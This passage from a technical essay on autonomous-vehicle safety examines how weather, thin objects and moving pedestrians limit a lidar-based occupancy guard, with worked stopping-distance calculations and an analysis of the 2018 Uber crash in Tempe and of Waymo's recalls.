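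Radar is less affected by fog, but weather can still weaken its signal. During the heaviest rain, which included some hail, the radar signal from a target 175 metres away dropped by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal strength. In a fog in March, the radar signal weakened over several hours while visibility stayed about the same. The researchers attribute this to water building up on the sensors and targets.

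In *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024) compared a radar and a lidar in an indoor test hall, with an adult dummy placed at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres. They tested both sensors in artificial rain of 16 and 98 millimetres per hour, and in fog with visibility of about 20 and 6 metres. Fog weakened the lidar much more than the radar, while rain affected the radar slightly more than the lidar in relative terms.

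Before counting the lidar points on the dummy, Weihmayr and colleagues corrected for false points by recording the same weather with no dummy present. This is reasonable for studying a sensor, but a guard on the road has no recording of the same fog without the pedestrian.

Other studies give a rough idea of how much bad weather shortens lidar's range. According to *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, Kutila and colleagues measured a 25% shorter detection distance in fog and snow, though they lacked accurate records of the visibility. Goodin and colleagues simulated rain of 45 millimetres per hour and found that the maximum distance for recognising an object fell by about 30%, or 5 metres, and the number of lidar points fell by 45%.

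Bad weather also adds false points to the lidar data. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) reports that lidar detects droplets in the air very close to the sensor, and that dense fog surrounds the sensor with a ring of false points. As with snow, the guard would either stop the car for these points or need a filter, which might also remove points from a person.

Puddles deflect the beams, so a puddle in front of an obstacle can remove the return from the road that Bansal and colleagues' algorithm needs there.

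### Dark clothing at a distance

Fog impairs a lidar more when a person wears dark clothing. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) tested a lidar on boards of known reflectance and a dummy, 15 metres away, in fog with visibility of 40 and 80 metres. The distance error grew when visibility was lower, the target was farther away or its surface was darker.

A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. For a surface that faces the lidar and fills the beam, the received light is roughly proportional to:

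ρ × e^(−2αR) / R²

Here ρ is the surface's reflectance, R is its distance and α is the rate at which the air absorbs or scatters light. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength, so α is about 3/V. The factor of 2 accounts for the light travelling to the object and back.

The lidar that Smith and colleagues used can detect a surface with 10% reflectance at 220 metres in clear air. The table gives ranges estimated with the formula for that surface and for one with 1.8% reflectance, which factory scanners must be able to detect.

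| Visibility | Range for 10% reflectance | Range for 1.8% reflectance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 220 m | 93 m |
| 200 m | 73 m | 47 m |
| 49 m | 32 m | 23 m |
| 20 m | 17 m | 13 m |

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 19 metres to stop on a dry road, including a fifth of a second to react. In the August fog at Cardington, with visibility of 49 metres, the lidar could detect a person in black clothing just in time. On a wet road where the car slows half as quickly, it needs about 35 metres, so it would hit the person. Wet weather can break two assumptions at once because it can shorten the lidar's range and lengthen the stopping distance.

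The estimates could be too high or too low. Weihmayr and colleagues had to reduce the fog loss predicted by a similar standard formula to about a fifth to match their lidar measurements, which suggests longer ranges. But the formula also ignores false points and water on the sensor's window, which would shorten the ranges. A carmaker would have to measure the ranges for its own sensor.

### Shapes that the guard cannot detect

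The guard misses some objects even in clear air. Bansal and colleagues proved versions of the detectability condition for sloping and raised objects, and these also show which ones the algorithm will miss. If an object's surface rises from the road at less than the 10-degree threshold, the algorithm treats it as road, however large it is. For example, it would miss a shallow loading ramp left in the lane.

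The algorithm can also miss a raised object if only one beam hits it. Detection then depends on the slope between that return and the return from the next beam down, which passed under the object and hit the road beyond.

Suppose a pole 10 centimetres thick sticks out sideways from a lorry, 1.1 metres above the road and 20 metres from the car. The beams of the Waymo lidar are on average about 11 centimetres apart at that distance, so at most one is likely to hit the pole. The next beam down reaches the road about 37 metres from the car. The slope between the two returns is only about 4 degrees, so the algorithm treats the pole as road.

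A thin sheet standing edge-on to the lidar may return no points, and a beam may pass through glass. A factory can keep such objects out of a robot's work area or mark them on a plan, but a carmaker cannot do this for a whole road network.

### Requirements for outdoor sensors

The factory scanner standard excludes outdoor use, but a separate IEC technical specification, TS 62998, covers sensors that protect people. Where engineers apply both documents, a type 2 scanner must meet the specification's performance class C and a type 3 scanner class D. Manufacturers now sell safety scanners for outdoor use, rated for stated limits of rain, fog and sunlight.

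The rating then covers a narrower requirement, that the scanner detects the test piece while the weather stays within the limits. Outside those limits, the operator has to stop the vehicle or take other precautions. The tested requirement now includes some of the weather that was previously left to assumptions, but somebody still has to notice when the limits have been passed.

Railway engineers have made a similar change at level crossings. Some British crossings use radar to check that the road between the barriers is clear before a train may pass. Radar can miss someone lying on the ground, so these crossings also have low-mounted lidar scanners. The engineers could replace "no people on the crossing" with "nothing above a certain size on the crossing" because nothing solid belongs there once the barriers are down. The sensors are also fixed, so engineers can test them against the same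 background for months, whereas the background for a car's sensors keeps changing.

### Whether the guard can monitor its assumptions

Supporters of the occupancy guard can reply that its assumptions concern things engineers can measure, such as visibility, reflectance and the width of an object, whereas they cannot measure "pedestrian" in this way. A guard could therefore monitor the conditions it depends on and slow the car when they get worse. Perception Simplex allows for this by using the lidar's current range in its formula for maximum speed when that range is shorter than the guaranteed distance.

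The Cardington results show that weather instruments alone are not enough for this. Even with five rain sensors on a 250-metre site, the rain rate was uncertain by up to about 20 millimetres per hour during the heaviest rain. Water on a camera's window sometimes blurred the image more in light rain than it had in earlier heavy rain. All three types of sensor took time to recover after the rain stopped, probably because they were still wet.

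The number of lidar points on a target was also misleading. It rose in rain and fog while signal strength fell, perhaps because wet surfaces scattered more light. A monitor that counted points would have rated the lidar as working better. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single weather measurement can determine when a sensor becomes untrustworthy, and that the vehicle will have to assess its sensors' performance itself.

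One way to do this is to check whether the lidar detects the road surface. The beam from a lidar 2.18 metres above the ground meets the road 30 metres away at an angle of only about 4 degrees, so little light comes back. If the asphalt reflects 15% of the light, the return is about as weak as one from an upright surface that reflects 1.1%. That is darker than the factory test piece, so a lidar that can still detect the road at 30 metres should also detect a person in black clothing there.

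With these figures, the road is a fainter target than the person in black beyond about 18 metres. In the August fog, the lidar would lose the road at about 22 metres and the person at about 23. The guard could then limit the car to a speed from which it can stop within 22 metres, about 54 km/h on the dry road and 39 km/h on the wet one. Like a light curtain, the guard would treat missing light as a sign of danger, so the car would slow unnecessarily if a puddle deflected the beams.

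If such a check caught nine in ten of the encounters where the assumptions fail, the second term in the bound would drop from 10 misses per million encounters to 1, provided that the learned system did no worse in the remaining encounters. The check suits fog because fog weakens every beam. It would not detect a sheet of glass in the lane, because the beams would pass through the glass and return from the road behind it, as they would if the lane were empty. For objects like this, engineers can only survey how often they appear on roads and include that frequency in q.

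## Whether a vehicle can drive on occupancy alone

Even when all its validity assumptions hold, an occupancy guard protects people only if the car is slow enough to stop for what the guard detects. Factory engineers can lengthen the separation distance or slow the robot until it can stop in time. A carmaker has less freedom, because a car that drives very slowly or keeps stopping is of little use and can cause crashes. Critics of the occupancy guard therefore ask how fast a car could go if its guard detected solid objects without identifying them.

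### How range limits speed

Suppose the guard and the brakes take half a second to respond, and the car then slows by 6 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, the stopping distance in metres is:

d = 0.5v + v²/12

The Waymo roof lidar that Bansal and colleagues analysed has a range of 75 metres. A car can travel at about 98 km/h and still stop within that distance, which is fast enough for city streets and many country roads.

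The maximum speed is lower when the car must stop for thin objects, because the width condition requires an obstacle to be at least as wide as the gap between neighbouring columns of beams. With columns 0.136 degrees apart, an object 70 millimetres wide, like the factory test piece that represents a leg, meets this condition only within about 29 metres. A car that must stop within that distance can travel at up to about 58 km/h.

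A standing adult's torso is wider than 70 millimetres, and a torso 25 centimetres wide meets the condition over the lidar's whole range. The lower limit therefore applies to posts, pipes and cables, and to people when only their legs are visible, for example below the trailer of a parked lorry.

On a wet road that halves the braking, the second term of the formula becomes v²/6.

| Object to detect | Distance of certain detection | Top speed, dry road | Top speed, wet road |
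|---|---|---|---|
| Wide enough at full range | 75 m | 98 km/h | 71 km/h |
| 70 mm wide | 29 m | 58 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 20 mm wide | 8 m | 27 km/h | 21 km/h |

These limits protect people only if the car uses the column that matches the road's grip. At 98 km/h on the wet road, the car would need about 136 metres to stop. If it first detected an obstacle 75 metres away, it would hit it at about 69 km/h. The guard must either measure the road's grip or always assume the road is wet.

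Haze and fog shorten the range further. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb in which a lidar's range is inversely proportional to how strongly the air absorbs light, so it drops to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. This would limit a vehicle with a 75-metre lidar to about 25 km/h in haze and a slow walking pace in fog. The rule is probably too pessimistic because it leaves out the way light spreads with distance, which is the main limit on range in clear air. In the previous section's estimates, which include spreading, a range of 220 metres fell to 32 metres when visibility was 49 metres.

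### Objects that might move

The calculation so far assumes that obstacles stay still. If a person standing 1.5 metres to the side of the car's path starts walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed assumed in factories, they enter it 0.94 seconds later. A guard that cannot tell a person from a lamp post has to allow for the same movement from every lamp post. If it must be able to stop the car within 0.94 seconds, and reacting takes half a second, the remaining 0.44 seconds of braking can stop the car from only about 9 km/h.

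This requirement is stricter than necessary, because the car only has to avoid hitting the person. If they step out far ahead, the car can stop in time. If they step out when the car is almost level with them, its front passes before they reach its path. At 50 km/h, the car needs 23 metres to stop and covers 13 metres in the 0.94 seconds they take to get there, so it endangers a person who steps out when it is between 13 and 23 metres away.

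This danger zone disappears if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance the car covers in the time t that the person needs to reach its path:

0.5v + v²/12 ≤ vt, which gives v ≤ 12(t − 0.5)

For t = 0.94 seconds, the limit is 19 km/h. The table gives both limits for objects at different distances from the path.

| Distance from the path | Time to enter it | Speed if the car must stop before then | Speed if the car may also pass first |
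|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.94 s | 9 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 2 m | 1.25 s | 16 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 3 m | 1.88 s | 30 km/h | 59 km/h |
| 4 m | 2.5 s | 43 km/h | 86 km/h |

To drive at 50 km/h under the more lenient rule, the car needs about 2.7 metres between its path and any upright object. City streets rarely have that much room. A car in the middle of a lane 3.3 metres wide has about 0.7 metres on each side, so a lamp post half a metre behind the kerb is only 1.2 metres from its path.

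Factory engineers treat space that a sensor cannot reach as occupied. A car that did the same would have to allow for a person standing between two parked vans, and if the vans were 1 metre from its path, it could drive at no more than about 5 km/h. Human drivers pass parked vans much faster and accept a small risk that somebody will step out. Guaranteeing safety against every possible movement therefore requires more caution than people expect of a careful driver.

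Stopping doesn't always help, either, because an oncoming car can swerve and hit a car that has already stopped. This is one reason Bansal and colleagues limit their guarantee to obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

### Guarding only what is already in the path

If the guard reacted only to objects in the car's path and the learned system handled prediction, the car could pass lamp posts at normal speed.

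Driving on occupancy alone puts people who step out late at risk. Suppose a person enters the path 15 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. With a reaction time of half a second, the car covers 7 metres before it brakes and hits the person at about 35 km/h. If the guard and brakes responded in a fifth of a second, the car would hit them at about 24 km/h. The guard makes the collision less severe, but only the learned system could have prevented it, by slowing the car before the person moved.

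If the guard cannot prevent a collision with someone who steps out late, developers cannot use its integrity rating to justify a lower one for the software that predicts people's movements. Under Kane and colleagues' test, which assumes the complex part is malicious, that software remains safety-relevant. The guard can still take over the strict requirement for objects already in the path that the car has room to stop for.

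### Using measured speed without class

A guard can also measure how objects are moving without classifying them. Someone walking towards the road changes position between lidar scans, while a lamp post does not. If each position is accurate to 2 centimetres, a speed calculated from two scans a tenth of a second apart could be wrong by 0.4 metres per second. Measuring over half a second reduces the error to 0.08 metres per second, but uses time the car may need for braking.

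Perception Simplex works this way, allowing for an assumed maximum acceleration. This handles a person already walking, but a person standing at the kerb has the same measured speed as a lamp post, so the guard's response depends on the assumed acceleration. If the guard is set to assume that an object 1.5 metres from the path can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the object needs 1.7 seconds to get there, and the car may pass at up to 53 km/h. The limit falls to 31 km/h at 2 metres per second squared and 22 km/h at 3.

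No single value suits everything on a street. A value low enough for lamp posts gives no protection if a child runs, and one high enough for a motorcycle makes the car crawl past every post. Setting a different value for each kind of object requires knowing its class, which occupancy alone does not provide.

Perception Simplex avoids most of this slowing because it applies the calculation only to obstacles that the learned system has missed. The car does not slow for lamp posts that the learned system reports. For the same reason, the guard does nothing when the learned system reports a person but predicts their movements wrongly.

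A guard could also use a map to ignore fixed objects. Factory engineers can set a light curtain to ignore a conveyor table in a fixed place, and a carmaker could similarly record every lamp post on a route. The guard could then disregard a post if the lidar found the right shape in the right place, without classifying anything. But a person standing against the post might be hard to separate from it, and somebody would have to keep the map correct. Uber's test cars already used maps that recorded kerbs, signs and buildings, and their software would engage only on mapped routes.

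### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo driving itself at about 70 km/h, with one operator on board. The road was dry and the street lamps were lit. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded. The distances in the table are approximate and mostly calculated from the recorded speeds.

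| Time before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | Vehicle, from radar | None |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Other, from lidar | Not moving |
| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 to 52 m | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Not moving |
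| 2.5 s | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used each object's label to predict its path. It gave each vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, treated them as stationary, and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. Although it also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, it could predict their paths from their measured speed if it kept labelling them pedestrians, but it never gave Herzberg that label.

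Each time the label changed, the software also discarded her previous positions, so it had no record of movement to show that she was crossing the road. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software combined that record with the goal for the label and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Although she walked steadily across the road, the software never predicted that she would continue across it.

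Bansal and colleagues classify this as a failure to detect that an obstacle exists, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out that the sensors had detected her and blame the unstable labels.

The account of Hekmatnejad and colleagues better fits the NTSB's finding that the software kept tracking Herzberg until the crash and, 1.5 seconds before impact, planned to steer around her. If Uber's detections covered her position well enough, Perception Simplex would not have braked, because it responds only to missed obstacles.

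The record also shows that detecting an object without classifying it was not enough by itself. The label "other" is close to an occupancy claim, since it means that something is there but the software cannot classify it. Uber's software gave the pedestrian that label when she was about 100 metres away, more than twice the distance the car needed to stop. It then disregarded her while she was still outside the car's path, as a guard restricted to that path would have done.

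A guard that acted on occupancy itself could still have helped. Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, about 28 metres ahead. If a guard had then braked at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's software allowed, the car would have hit her at about 15 km/h with a reaction time of a tenth of a second, or about 41 km/h with half a second. The actual speed at impact was 63 km/h. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in time if the guard had reacted within a tenth of a second.

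A guard that also measured her speed could have acted earlier. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needed about 3 seconds to stop. Three seconds before impact, it was about 58 metres away and could have stopped in about 31. A projection from her walking speed at that point would have put her in front of the car. This works without classifying her but needs her previous positions, which Uber's software threw away.

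Predicting this crossing did not require classifying her, because she was already walking. The labels "vehicle" and "bicycle" did harm, because they led to a wrong assumption about where she was going. But the crash provides little evidence about the harder case of a person who stands still at the kerb and then steps out.

The changing labels could themselves have served as a warning. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rule that an object must keep its class would have been broken by 3.8 seconds before impact, when the label changed from "vehicle" to "other" and the car was about 72 metres away. A planner that then allowed for every way the object might move would have had time to slow gently.

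### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to steer around Herzberg. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it didn't alert her. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the crash.

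Besides the delay, the software limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. If the car had started braking at once under that limit, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. When the software calculated that it could not prevent a collision within its limits, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

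The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system could detect pedestrians and might have acted as a guard, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. A guard is not independent of the system it checks if the two share a radar band and a brake controller, even if different companies make them.

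After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's previous positions when its label changed, no longer suppressed braking, and braked even when that would only reduce the impact. Uber also set a higher limit, 20 m/s³, on how quickly braking could increase. With this limit and no delay, braking that began 1.2 seconds before the crash would have lowered the speed at impact to about 37 km/h. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

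At the investigators' request, Uber ran a later version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that this version classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. That is about a second earlier than the speed-based guard in the calculation above, and early enough to stop without emergency braking. The result shows what correct classification can add. But Uber ran the test itself, on a single case that its engineers had already studied. The software also included other changes, so the test does not show which one made the difference.

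### What false stops cost

False stops can undermine a guard. Uber's engineers had a system that detected an emergency, but they prevented it from braking because they did not trust it. An occupancy guard has the same problem if it stops for exhaust fumes, blown leaves or a lamp post on a bend.

The *Vehicle Automation Report* gives Uber's reason for the delay but not the number of false alarms that led to it. Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay, together with its other changes, had not led to more hard braking for hazards that weren't there. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because when public testing resumed, the cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). By the stopping formula above, a car needs about 16 metres to stop from that speed, compared with about 44 from 45 mph (72 km/h), so there is much less road on which a false detection could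 make it brake.

The report also lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars while they were driving themselves, from September 2016 to March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes. Unexpected braking by the test cars could explain the rear-end crashes, but the figures don't establish this, because the report doesn't say how often the cars had braked needlessly or how far they had driven, and cars with human drivers also get hit from behind.

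A needless stop can be dangerous on the road. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes needlessly at 6 metres per second squared. The driver behind is following one second back at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first at about 33 km/h. With a two-second gap, it stops in time. The guard's designers cannot control the gap, so each false stop carries some risk. In a factory, a stopped robot only delays production.

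The acceptable error rate per check depends on how often the guard checks. A lidar that turns ten times a second produces 36,000 scans an hour. If one scan in 100,000 contains a false obstacle in the car's path, and the guard brakes for each, the car stops needlessly about once every three hours. Requiring the same obstacle in two successive scans would make such stops extremely rare if the errors were independent. This delays braking by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres, far less than the 20 metres Uber's car could travel during its one-second delay. But a cloud of exhaust lasts for many scans, so its false returns are not independent and repeated scans do little to remove them.

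Timing differences cause some stops too. In Perception Simplex, the guard took 7 milliseconds on average to detect obstacles, while Apollo's main detection step took 69 and sometimes 129. The guard can therefore detect a new obstacle before Apollo has finished processing it, and may wrongly conclude that Apollo missed it. When Bansal and colleagues compared driving with and without the guard, the only significant difference came when the guard detected the obstacle before Apollo did. Waiting for Apollo would avoid this, but the vehicle could travel up to about 2 metres further at 50 km/h.

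A guard can respond to an obstacle with less than full braking. Synergistic Simplex, for example, only releases the throttle for obstacles in the next lane, though this relies on unverified lane boundaries. Its simulations also did not include a following driver who might fail to stop.

A guard could reduce the harm without any learned input by limiting the car's speed before it reaches a doubtful object, so that it can stop more gently. This would make trips longer. Using the speed from the lamp-post calculation, a car on a 5-kilometre street lined with posts 1.5 metres from its path would take about 16 minutes at 19 km/h, instead of 6 minutes at 50 km/h.

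### Fixed objects and the Waymo recalls

Two recalls by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, show that even poles and gates present difficulties. They look like the easiest case for an occupancy guard, because the car must not hit them and they will not step into the road.

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car that was pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at about 13 km/h. The following month, Waymo recalled its 672 driverless cars to change their software. It told the US road safety regulator that the software had given the pole a low damage score and that the map did not show the hard edge between the alley and the pole.

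The fault thus lay in how the software scored the pole and how the map represented its surroundings. A guard that braked for any solid object in the path would have ignored the damage score. At 13 km/h the car needed only about 3 metres to stop, so the guard could probably have prevented the crash. It would have needed sensors mounted low on the car, because the roof lidar in Bansal and colleagues' analysis is not guaranteed to detect anything closer than 6.7 metres.

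The crash therefore supports the occupancy guard, but a car also needs to judge which objects it may touch. Twigs overhang alleys, and paper and leaves lie on the road. A car that treated them all like utility poles would get stuck. Software can ignore objects below a minimum height and width, but a hedge that spills over the kerb may be larger than a post that could wreck the car.

In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because, with an earlier version of their software, they could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. The cars had been in 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none of which injured anyone, and Waymo had already updated the software.

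These objects are hard for a lidar guard to detect in the first place, for the same reason as the pole sticking out of a lorry. Suppose a level chain 3 centimetres thick hangs 60 centimetres above the road. At 20 metres, the beams of the Waymo lidar would miss it about three times in four. Even if one hit, the slope between that return and the next one down would be too shallow for Depth Clustering to detect the chain until the car was about 10 metres away. From there, the car could stop if it were travelling at 30 km/h or less.

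A sagging chain would cross more of the beams, and a different sensor or algorithm might do better. But engineers would have to include chains in the guard's specification, which they could do without defining "chain" by setting a minimum thickness and height above the road for the obstacles it must detect. The recalled cars show why these numbers matter. A guard specified only for upright obstacles as tall as a car's bumper could meet its requirement and still let a car drive into a chain.

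Even when the guard detects the barrier and stops the car, it does not determine what the car should do next. A barrier at a car park rises when a driver takes a ticket, and one at a level crossing rises after the train has passed. A chain across a private drive may stay there for years. All three are occupied space, so the guard stops the car each time. The learned system has to work out whether to wait, turn round or call for help. An error usually causes a delay, but it can be dangerous if the car has stopped on railway tracks or in the way of an ambulance.

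### What class adds to safety

An object's class matters most before the object enters the path. A person standing at the kerb and a lamp post beside them have the same occupied shape and measured speed, but the person might move. If the learned system reports a person, the car can slow down before that person moves, whereas it can keep its speed for a post.

These two uses of class need different levels of trust. A car that slows down because of a mistaken report of "person" loses time or stops needlessly, but one that keeps its speed because of a mistaken report of "post" can kill someone. Developers can therefore let unverified class claims add caution to whatever the guard requires, but they need strong evidence before letting a class claim remove caution. The lamp-post problem is difficult because driving at normal speed along an ordinary street requires removing caution for almost every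 object beside the road.

Suppose a car passes 200 upright objects near the kerb, one of which is a person. A guard that allows for any of them moving slows the car 200 times to protect that one person. A learned system that recognises 99 people in 100 slows it about once, plus once for each false report. If one person in 1,000 steps out in front of the car, about one in 100,000 steps out without the learned system having recognised them. A guard that covers only the car's path still brakes for that person, which reduces the impact, or prevents the collision if they step out far enough ahead.

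The figure of 99 in 100 has to come from testing, and the people the network misses may be the most likely to step out. Children are smaller and more often partly hidden, and they are more likely to run. If the network misses 1 adult in 200 but 1 child in 20, an average over both understates how often it misses children. Developers would have to measure the miss rate separately for people who are more likely to step out and for places where stepping out is common.

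Knowing an object's class also helps the car choose how to respond when it cannot avoid a collision, as in the deer example. An occupancy guard can only make such choices rarer, by stopping the car while there is still room.
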